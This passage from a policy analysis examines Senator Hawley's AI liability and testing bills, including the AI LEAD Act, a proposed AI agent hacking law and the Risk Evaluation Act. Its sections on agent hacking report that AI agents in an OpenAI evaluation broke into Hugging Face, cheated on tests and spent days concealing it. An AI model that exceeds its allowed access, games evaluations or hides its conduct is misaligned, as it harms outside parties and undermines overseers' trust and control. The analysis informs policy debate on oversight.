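Individuals, their legal representatives and classes of individuals could sue for damages, court orders and attorney fees. State attorneys general could sue too, and the US Attorney General could also seek civil penalties, though the bill sets no amount. The clause that creates the right to sue does not mention businesses, even though the section headings refer to harm to a "business or consumer" and the definition of a claimant includes corporations. A company that lost money because of a faulty AI system might therefore be unable to sue under the act.

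Claimants would have four years to sue from when they discovered, or should have discovered, the harm and its cause. For a minor, the four years would start at age 18, so someone harmed at 14 could normally sue until 22.

The AI LEAD Act would void terms of service that waive a user's rights, rule out a forum or unreasonably limit liability. The $100 cap that Jane Doe described to senators would almost certainly be void. It is less clear whether the bill would void the clause that forced her into arbitration, because it does not mention arbitration by name. In *CompuCredit v. Greenwood* (2012), the Supreme Court enforced an arbitration clause even though the statute gave consumers a right to sue and voided waivers, because Congress had not clearly overridden federal arbitration law. The AI LEAD Act's reference to forums is stronger than that statute's wording, but a company would certainly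 contest it.

The AI LEAD Act also doesn't mention Section 230. It creates a right to sue but leaves the immunity question unchanged, whereas the 2023 bill would have removed immunity without creating a right to sue. If a court accepted OpenAI's Section 230 defense, the same defense might work against a claim under the AI LEAD Act. The act's sponsors presumably expect courts to treat these suits as complaints about a product's design rather than published content, as Conway largely did on the separate question of free speech.

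### Who pays when one company builds on another's model?

Suppose a ten-person company builds a companion app on a large developer's model. A 15-year-old girl uses the app, its chatbot encourages her to hurt herself, and she does. Her parents sue both companies.

The small company is a deployer, meaning someone who uses or operates the system, if it added only a name, a screen design and instructions about which character to play, and the developer allows companion apps. The court would have to dismiss the small company from the case on request, as long as the developer was a party to the case, within the court's jurisdiction and able to pay. The developer would then pay if the parents proved one of the four claims. But if the developer's rules barred companion apps for minors and the small company deliberately ignored them, that would be intentional misuse, and the small company would be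 liable as though it were the developer.

If the small company retrained the model to remove the safeguards that respond to talk of suicide, that would be a "substantial modification" if it altered the model's function or intended use and the large developer had neither authorized nor reasonably anticipated it. The small company would then be liable as a developer. The large developer would escape strict liability only if the modification was the sole cause of the harm, and the parents could still argue that the large developer was careless to make the safeguards so easy to remove. If both companies contributed to the harm, each may be "jointly and severally liable for the portion of harm caused by that person's conduct." This wording is muddled, because joint and several liability usually lets a claimant collect the whole sum from either defendant.

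Finally, if the model's developer is bankrupt or beyond the court's reach, the small company stands in for it and may owe everything the developer would have owed, even if it changed nothing and took every care. It could seek reimbursement, but only from that same developer. The parents get a defendant who can pay, at least in principle, but the small company carries a risk it could do little to control.

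To make this last case rarer, the bill would bar foreign developers from deploying their systems in the United States until they name an agent there to accept legal papers. The Attorney General would keep a public list of these agents. Having an agent makes it easier to start a lawsuit but does not ensure that a company with no American assets pays the judgment.

All three results assume that the small company is only a deployer. The bill defines a developer as anyone who "designs, codes, produces, owns, or substantially modifies" an AI system, and its definition of an AI system includes applications. The companion app is arguably an AI system in its own right, and the small company designed it. If so, the company would be liable for the app's defects in every version of the example, and the rules for deployers would protect far fewer startups than they appear to.

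### How good are the objections?

The bill's clearest flaw is the breadth of that definition. It covers any software that makes or facilitates "predictions, recommendations, actions, or decisions" with algorithmic or computational methods, "whether dynamic or static." That includes navigation apps and probably spreadsheets that forecast sales. The definition would bring much of the software industry under a new federal liability law, although companies would be liable only if a claimant proved one of the four claims. The sponsors promote the bill with stories about chatbots, and they could narrow the definition without giving up much.

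The objection to retroactivity is more principled. The act would apply to any suit filed after enactment, even if the harm came earlier, and Mondaq's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* identifies this as a possible due process and fairness problem. The provision would probably survive in court, since the Supreme Court accepted in *Landgraf v. USI Film Products* (1994) that Congress may apply civil liability to past conduct if it does so clearly. The fairness objection is stronger. The sponsors mainly argue that liability will make companies design safer products, but it can't change how a company designed a chatbot it released in 2023. Retroactivity can only serve to compensate people, and the sponsors should defend it on that basis.

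Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) predicts that this bill and another of Hawley's would set back American AI and the economy. The sponsors say in a one-page summary, from the Senate Judiciary Committee, that the bill does not stop companies from innovating and only gives them a reason to build safely. Neither side offers much evidence. Small firms face a more specific risk than either side acknowledges, because the bill does not exempt them and the stand-in rule would fall hardest on those that build on models from financially weak or distant developers. Many would need insurance or would pay more for a model from a well-funded company.

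In the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims to Sue AI Companies*, Hawley says parents can sue the maker of a faulty toy car that hurts their child, and asks why the law should treat AI differently. This comparison also helps his critics, because parents normally bring such suits under state law, as Garcia did. If state courts can adapt to AI, a federal law may be unnecessary. Supporters answer that adaptation is slow and uncertain, and the *Garcia* settlement supports their point, since it ended the leading case before an appeals court could rule. The Center for Humane Technology's *New AI LEAD Act Sets Out to Hold Companies Liable* argues on moral grounds that companies should be responsible for the AI products they make.

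The bill would give families more certainty than it would give companies. It would set a minimum standard, overriding state law only where the two conflict and letting states adopt stronger protections. *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*, from the law firm Leake & Andersson, counts about 100 AI measures that 38 states enacted in 2025. Companies would still face those measures, along with the new federal claims. A minimum standard cannot give a company that operates in every state the "more predictable legal outcomes" promised in the bill's findings.

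The bill had made no visible progress by August 2026, when PolicyRisk's *AI LEAD Act* still listed it as introduced.

In July 2025, Hawley and Blumenthal introduced a separate bill, the AI Accountability and Personal Data Protection Act (S. 2367), which would let people sue companies that exploit their personal data or copyrighted works without consent, including to train AI (Senator Josh Hawley's office, *Hawley, Blumenthal Unveil Bipartisan Bill Empowering Working Americans to Sue Big Tech*, 2025). The bill went to the Judiciary Committee, and *AI Accountability and Personal Data Protection Act* (wtfvote.us) lists no action since.

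### When an AI agent does the hacking

By September 2026 Hawley faced a different kind of harm. AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, had broken out of tests and into outside systems. The main example was OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports what Chris Painter, president of the testing group METR, told Hawley's subcommittee on September 30. Painter said that OpenAI launched about 10,000 agents in a cybersecurity evaluation, roughly 1,200 of them joined a shared message board, and some 700 took part in compromising Hugging Face. They had found ways to cheat on the tests and spent days trying to hide it. Hawley had invited Sam Altman to the hearing, but he declined. OpenAI told Roll Call that the invitation had arrived only the Friday before.

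Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told the senators to replace "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the published reports on the incident. The result, he said, would read like "a criminal indictment containing the defendant's own confession of guilt." The substitution shows how serious the conduct was, but it leaves out a legal difficulty. Nobody at OpenAI told the agents to attack Hugging Face, and under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, the main federal hacking law, prosecutors must generally prove that a defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorized.

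Lawyers disagree about how far that protects the companies. In *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, Johnson (2026) reports that Leonard Bailey, who once led the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, would not bring a charge under the present law. Bailey also doubts that an amendment would help, because hacking law is supposed to be neutral about technology. Elimu Kajunju, a privacy and AI attorney, thinks ignorance works as an excuse only once, because after several such incidents companies know what their agents can do. That is a good argument that a company was careless or even reckless, but it is weaker as proof of knowledge, because a company can know that agents sometimes break out without knowing that a given agent was about to enter a particular system.

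Civil suits avoid much of this problem. Ohm said state negligence and product liability law might already apply, as might federal and state bans on unfair or deceptive practices, though he expected "a lot of confusing case law." One test began the day before the hearing, when Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI under California's computer-access law over the Hugging Face breach. The group wants a court order, not damages. OpenAI calls the suit meritless but concedes that the breach was serious.

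Ohm also recommended strict liability, but Liu reports that he wanted it only for agents that cause physical injury, death or damage to critical infrastructure. LaCasse, in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*, adds that he proposed letting consumers sue developers and deployers under the hacking law when an agent carries out a cyberattack. The Hugging Face breach would probably fall outside his strict liability rule. Kurt Gaudette of the security firm Dragos told the senators about a case that came closer to meeting it, in which an attacker used an AI system against a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico. The system pointed the attacker toward the plant's control network and tried thousands of passwords, but the attempt failed because the utility had changed its default ones.

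Hawley's fellow Republicans were wary, though they said little against liability itself. Rick Scott of Florida stressed that the country must stay competitive with China. Joni Ernst of Iowa wanted safeguards alongside continued development and warned, "If we pause, we're not going to see China pause." Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, shared the worry. But Hawley was not proposing a pause. Liability might slow a company down by making it more careful, and his critics would need to show that this slowdown would do too much harm. Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, questioned their view of China, doubting that a government that controls its internet so tightly would let rogue agents run loose.

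### The Hawley-Murphy bill

Hawley and Murphy had probably not introduced their proposed AI Agent Accountability Act by early October. Hawley's October 1 release, carried by Targeted News Service, says they "announced" it, and LaCasse wrote a day later about plans to introduce it. Press accounts give no bill number and do not quote the text, so its contents are known only from summaries.

The bill would amend the 1986 hacking law to cover both operators and developers of AI agents, with civil and criminal penalties. According to *AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law* (Mills, 2026), a developer would be liable if it knew or had reason to know what its system could do and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place. This standard is much easier to prove than intent. After the summer's incidents, no large AI company could plausibly claim ignorance, so the dispute would be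 over which safeguards were reasonable.

The standard for operators is less clear. According to Mills, an operator is liable for knowingly running an agent that recklessly causes damage. According to a Taiwanese report, *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), an operator is liable if it knows that its agent will recklessly cause damage. The difference could decide a case like Hugging Face, where OpenAI was both developer and operator. OpenAI knew it was running the agents, but no evidence from the hearing suggests it knew they would attack. Both versions also attribute recklessness to the agent, although recklessness in criminal law is a human state of mind.

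The same report says that federal and state attorneys general could act against violators, and that Murphy raised the possibility of prison for executives. States do not normally prosecute federal crimes, so their role would probably be civil.

At the hearing, Hawley summarized his principle as "if you break it, you pay for it," which describes strict liability. The bill is narrower, since a developer with reasonable safeguards would owe nothing under it even if its agent crashed a hospital's computers. In the House, Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, has a draft bill, the CLAIM Act, that would make it easier for third parties to sue developers over harm their agents cause, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026).

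## Would Hawley's proposals make the government test or license advanced AI?

Hawley wants the government to examine the most powerful AI systems before the public can use them, not only to allow lawsuits after harm occurs. In 2023 he and Blumenthal proposed licensing the companies that build such systems. Their 2025 bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, is less strict. It would require companies to take part in federal tests but would still let them release a model that did badly.

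### The 2023 plan for licenses

In 2023, Hawley was the senior Republican on the Senate Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law, and he and its Democratic chairman, Richard Blumenthal, held a series of hearings on AI. In May, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, recommended an agency that would license AI above a certain level of capability and revoke the licenses of companies that broke safety standards. In July, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that within two or three years AI might enable many more people to carry out biological attacks. Two leading computer scientists, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, joined him in asking for regulation. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, endorsed licensing in September. The companies' support is weaker evidence for licensing than it looks, because a large company can afford a license more easily than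 the startups that compete with it.

The two senators announced their framework on September 8, 2023, four days before Smith testified. The document, from Senator Blumenthal's office, has five parts:

- An independent body would license companies that develop sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses, such as facial recognition. To qualify, companies would need programs for managing risk, testing models before release, governing data and reporting incidents. The body could audit them.
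- People harmed by AI could sue, and Section 230 would not protect AI companies.
- Export controls and sanctions would limit the transfer of advanced models and hardware to China, Russia and other adversaries.
- Developers would disclose essential facts about their models' training data, accuracy and limits, and the oversight body would keep a public database that included serious failures.
- Consumers could ask for a human to review decisions AI made about them, and generative AI involving children would face strict limits, an idea Hawley later pursued in the GUARD Act.

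Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed legislative proposal ready by the end of that year, according to Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation*. He and Hawley never introduced the framework as a single bill. Hawley has since put most of its ideas on liability and children into separate bills, but none creates a licensing body.

### What the 2025 bill requires

Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the Risk Evaluation Act, S. 2938, on September 29, 2025. The bill's text, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), defines an advanced AI system as one trained with more than 10^26 (a hundred septillion) computing operations. The energy secretary could propose another definition, but it would take effect only if Congress enacted a joint resolution approving it, which is about as hard as passing a new law.

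The duties would apply to anyone who designs, codes, produces, owns or substantially modifies such a system for commercial use, and they could begin when a developer takes steps to start a training run. A developer would have to take part in an Energy Department testing program and hand over, on request, whatever the program needs. That could include the system's code, training data, architectural details and weights (the numbers a model learns in training). Anyone with the weights can run a copy of the model. A developer that refused could not release its system and would be fined at least $1 million for each day of violation.

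The department would have 90 days to set up the program. Its tests would measure how likely a system is to cause an "adverse AI incident." That term covers:

- loss of control;
- a risk of weaponization by an adversary;
- threats to critical infrastructure;
- "a significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition, and healthy labor markets";
- scheming, meaning that a system deceives its designers or operators, for example by hiding its abilities or trying to defeat oversight;
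- attempts at any of these.

Red teams, specialists who attack a system to find its weaknesses, would try to get past its safeguards. Outside experts would make their own assessments where feasible. Each developer would receive a report on its results.

The definition of loss of control is extremely broad because it covers any behavior contrary to a system's instructions. It would include a chatbot that writes 200 words when its operator set a limit of 100, as well as one that disables its own off switch. Unless testers counted minor and serious cases separately, Congress would learn little from the totals they sent. The breadth matters less here than it would in a liability law, since no penalty depends on the definition.

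Within 360 days of enactment, the energy secretary would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight. It would recommend standards, certification and licensing requirements, and outline continuous monitoring of AI hardware and cloud computing. If the program took the full 90 days allowed to start, the plan would draw on at most nine months of testing. The secretary would update the plan every year until the program ended, which would happen after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

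The department would also have to develop options, "including potential nationalization," for preventing or managing artificial superintelligence if it seemed likely to arise. The bill defines superintelligence as AI that can work autonomously for long periods, match or exceed people at most tasks, and potentially alter itself in ways that escape human control. The department would only have to develop these options, and the bill doesn't let it take over a company, though Reason calls the clause ominous.

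### Is it an approval system?

The bill sets no safety criteria that a model must meet before release. A developer may release a model as long as it is taking part in the program and has supplied what the department asked for. If the red team found that a model lies to its operators in half the tests and explains how to attack a power station, the developer would get a report of these findings and could release the model the same day. Nextgov/FCW's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market*, however, reports that the bill would bar release until a model meets "required safety criteria," and Reason likewise writes of "testing and approval."

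Hawley's office is more accurate in its press release, *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025), where it promises "real transparency" by making developers submit information before they deploy.

Dean Ball of the Foundation for American Innovation, a technology think tank, described the bill more harshly as "a federally mandated veto point on the future of AI," Reason reports. Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) similarly calls it "a de facto regulatory scheme," even though the bill gives the department no direct power to regulate. Ball's argument is stronger than the lack of a safety standard suggests, because the bill never says what taking part involves, when testing must end or how a developer can appeal. An energy secretary who disliked a model could keep asking for more material and argue that the developer had not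 yet complied. The developer could sue, but in this industry a delay of several months may hurt as much as a refusal. A deadline for completing the tests would remove much of this risk.

### Would it have stopped the 2026 break-ins?

The 2026 hacking incidents expose a different gap. According to Senator Banks's office, several days passed before anyone identified an OpenAI model as responsible for the Hugging Face breach, and Anthropic's models had also reached outside systems (*Sen. Banks Recommends Oversight of Unreleased AI Models*, 2026).

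If the bill had been law and OpenAI's models had exceeded the threshold, the company would have had to enter them in the program, because the duty to take part can begin with a training run. Federal testers might then have noticed the danger early. But the ban on deployment would not have applied, because the bill defines deployment as giving access to a system outside the developer's custody, and OpenAI was running the models itself. The company also would not have had to report the breach, because developers only have to answer requests, and the department would have had to know what to ask. The 2023 framework was stronger because it made incident reporting a condition of a license.

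Marius Hobbhahn, who founded the testing group Apollo Research, told Hawley's subcommittee in September 2026 that evaluations should be required during development and internal use, Roll Call reported. The bill would allow the Energy Department to run such tests but would not require it to, and the department could not order a company to stop using a model internally.

### The threshold and the fine in numbers

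Engineers often estimate training compute as six operations per parameter for each token, or fragment of text. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, uses 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. This formula gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a thirtieth of the threshold. The research group Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, released in 2023, took about a fifth of the threshold, and that training xAI's Grok 3, released in early 2025, took more than four times the threshold.

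The leading American models of 2026, such as OpenAI's GPT-5.6, Anthropic's Fable and their successors, very probably exceed it too, but outsiders cannot confirm this because the developers do not publish the figures. The bill does not require developers to declare how much computing power they have used, so the department would have to find out for itself which models the law covers.

Thirty days of the minimum fine would come to $30 million. That is less than one day's revenue for OpenAI, which reportedly took in about $13 billion in 2025, and about 40 minutes' revenue for Google's parent company, Alphabet, which took in about $400 billion. The minimum is therefore not "high enough to bite even the sector's largest companies," as Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes the penalty. A company eager to launch a flagship model might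 decide to pay, although the bill sets no maximum and a court could presumably impose more. The minimum would be much more serious for a startup or university that had substantially modified a large open model, because the bill offers no lower fine for small developers.

### Security, cost and China

A government that holds copies of model weights becomes a target for spies. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Is a Disaster* (2026) makes this objection to a draft law by Marsha Blackburn that contains the same testing program. It counts 159 successful intrusions at the Energy Department between 2010 and 2014, and cites a Russian breach of the department's business networks in 2020 and a 2025 breach at a plant that makes parts for nuclear weapons. The risk is serious, and the bill has no provisions for protecting the weights, but it also doesn't require the department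 to collect them. Testers could work on the developer's own computers, and the senators could amend the bill to make that the normal procedure.

The think tank is also right that the department would get no new money for a demanding program it must set up in 90 days. The think tank would rather strengthen the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department body that tests models by agreement with companies. Biometric Update points to the Energy Department's supercomputers and its experience in national security research. Either agency could probably do the work if Congress paid for it.

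Reason sees a greater harm in companies spending time and resources on compliance while they compete with China. The bill applies to foreign developers that release models for American use, but a fine is hard to collect from a company in Beijing, and a model trained with as little computing power as DeepSeek-V3 would fall below the threshold, so American companies would bear most of the burden. How much the bill slowed them would depend on how long testing took, which the bill doesn't specify.

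Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, supports the bill in FedScoop's *Energy Department would host AI risk program under Senate bill*. He argues that Congress needs to get serious about oversight if developers are right that AI could supersede human intelligence. That is a good reason to test the models, but it doesn't show how much harm a delay would do.

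DeepSeek-V3 also illustrates why computing power is an imperfect measure of danger. Better algorithms let developers build more capable models with the same computing power, so a dangerous system might fall below the bill's threshold. Still, the threshold is a sensible way to choose which models to examine first, because a developer can estimate computing power before training starts but can't know a model's abilities until it is tested. The threshold will become less useful as algorithms improve, and it is hard to update because changing it requires a joint resolution. Daniel Ho of Stanford, quoted in Biometric Update, would add reporting of harm after release because testing beforehand "is not enough." The bill has no such reporting system.

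### Voluntary tests with real consequences

While the bill was pending, the Trump administration began its own program. Reddy explains in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* that an executive order of June 2, 2026 directed national security agencies to build a classified benchmark of AI models' hacking abilities and design a voluntary process for reviewing unreleased models. The order states that it does not create mandatory licensing. According to Just Security, a mandatory system would need a basis in existing law or a new act of Congress.

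The government soon influenced model releases anyway. On June 12 the Commerce Department used a rarely invoked power to make Anthropic suspend its most advanced models, which became available again on July 1. Two weeks after the order to Anthropic, OpenAI confirmed that it would first release GPT-5.6 only to organizations the government had vetted, because of pressure from the administration. OpenAI objected to making this restriction the long-term default, according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026).

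The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) concludes that the voluntary program was in fact compulsory preapproval. The liberal Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* agrees, and reports that the administration finalized its framework in August without publishing it. The order to Anthropic used a separate legal power, so it does not prove that the tests are compulsory, but a company that has seen the government use that power has less freedom to refuse a test.

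The voluntary system has restricted releases in ways that Hawley's mandatory one does not expressly allow. Hawley welcomes the informal testing and wants to "put a little more process around it and firm it up," he said in Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). His bill would give developers a public statute and bind later administrations, but it would leave in place the power that the Commerce Department used in June.

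### The September letter and the bill's rivals

In September 2026, current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI publicly warned that their companies' products posed existential risks. Days later, Hawley and Blumenthal wrote to congressional leaders to press for a vote. They said that "industry-led evaluations are not enough" and cited the swarms of agents that had hacked outside systems, as Solender reported.

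Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax. He wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, and that the government already has "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over the companies. The events of June support his claim about the government's power, but they also show how much the rules now depend on one administration's choices. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that companies "can self-police" and that a moratorium on AI development would make the country lose its lead over China, though Hawley and Blumenthal's bill contains no moratorium.

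At the end of the month, Trump announced that AI executives had signed safety commitments, which he called "morally binding." In a coalition letter, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) had already told the Senate that voluntary commitments cover only what companies allow, and asked for mandatory, independent audits.

S. 2938 has been in Ted Cruz's Commerce Committee since it was introduced. Hawley does not sit on that committee, so he has less influence there than he had over the GUARD Act in the Judiciary Committee. Blackburn became the second cosponsor in March 2026, according to the legislative tracker PRIA. LegisLetter's *S. 2938* lists no action after the referral to committee, and there were no reports of a vote by early December.

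Cruz was negotiating a different bill with John Thune and Amy Klobuchar. It would let the government block unsafe models and let companies challenge the decision in court, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the Senate's bipartisan talks had stalled by September 29.

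Three newer proposals go further than Hawley's. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act and a draft SAFE AI Act from two House Democrats and a Republican. All three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department.

| Proposal | Who would test models | When the government could block a release |
|---|---|---|
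| 2023 framework | Companies, subject to audits | When the developer had no license |
| Risk Evaluation Act | Energy Department, with outside experts where feasible | When the developer did not take part or supply information |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organizations | Until it had approved the model |
| FRONTIER Act | Independent organizations | When it judged the model dangerous |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside companies | When it judged the model unacceptably dangerous |

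The SAFE AI Act would also cover models that companies use only internally, which is where the 2026 break-ins began. Most of its rules would take effect after 18 months. The White House is moving faster and has told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by December 31.

### Jobs and data centers

Hawley also counts lost jobs and higher electricity bills among the risks of AI. In November 2025 he and Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, introduced a bill that would make large companies and federal agencies report AI-related layoffs to the Labor Department. According to Newsweek, his GRID Act would require data centers to have their own power sources and disclose how much electricity they use. After heavy Republican losses in the November 2026 midterms, he called for a moratorium on data centers. Halting construction would go well beyond testing or liability, because it would limit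 the computing power available to every AI developer, including careful ones. Matt Hasan, an economist, told Newsweek that Hawley had identified a real problem with electricity costs but that a national moratorium was "a blunt and economically costly response." If the aim is to protect households from higher bills, the GRID Act is a more direct way to do it.
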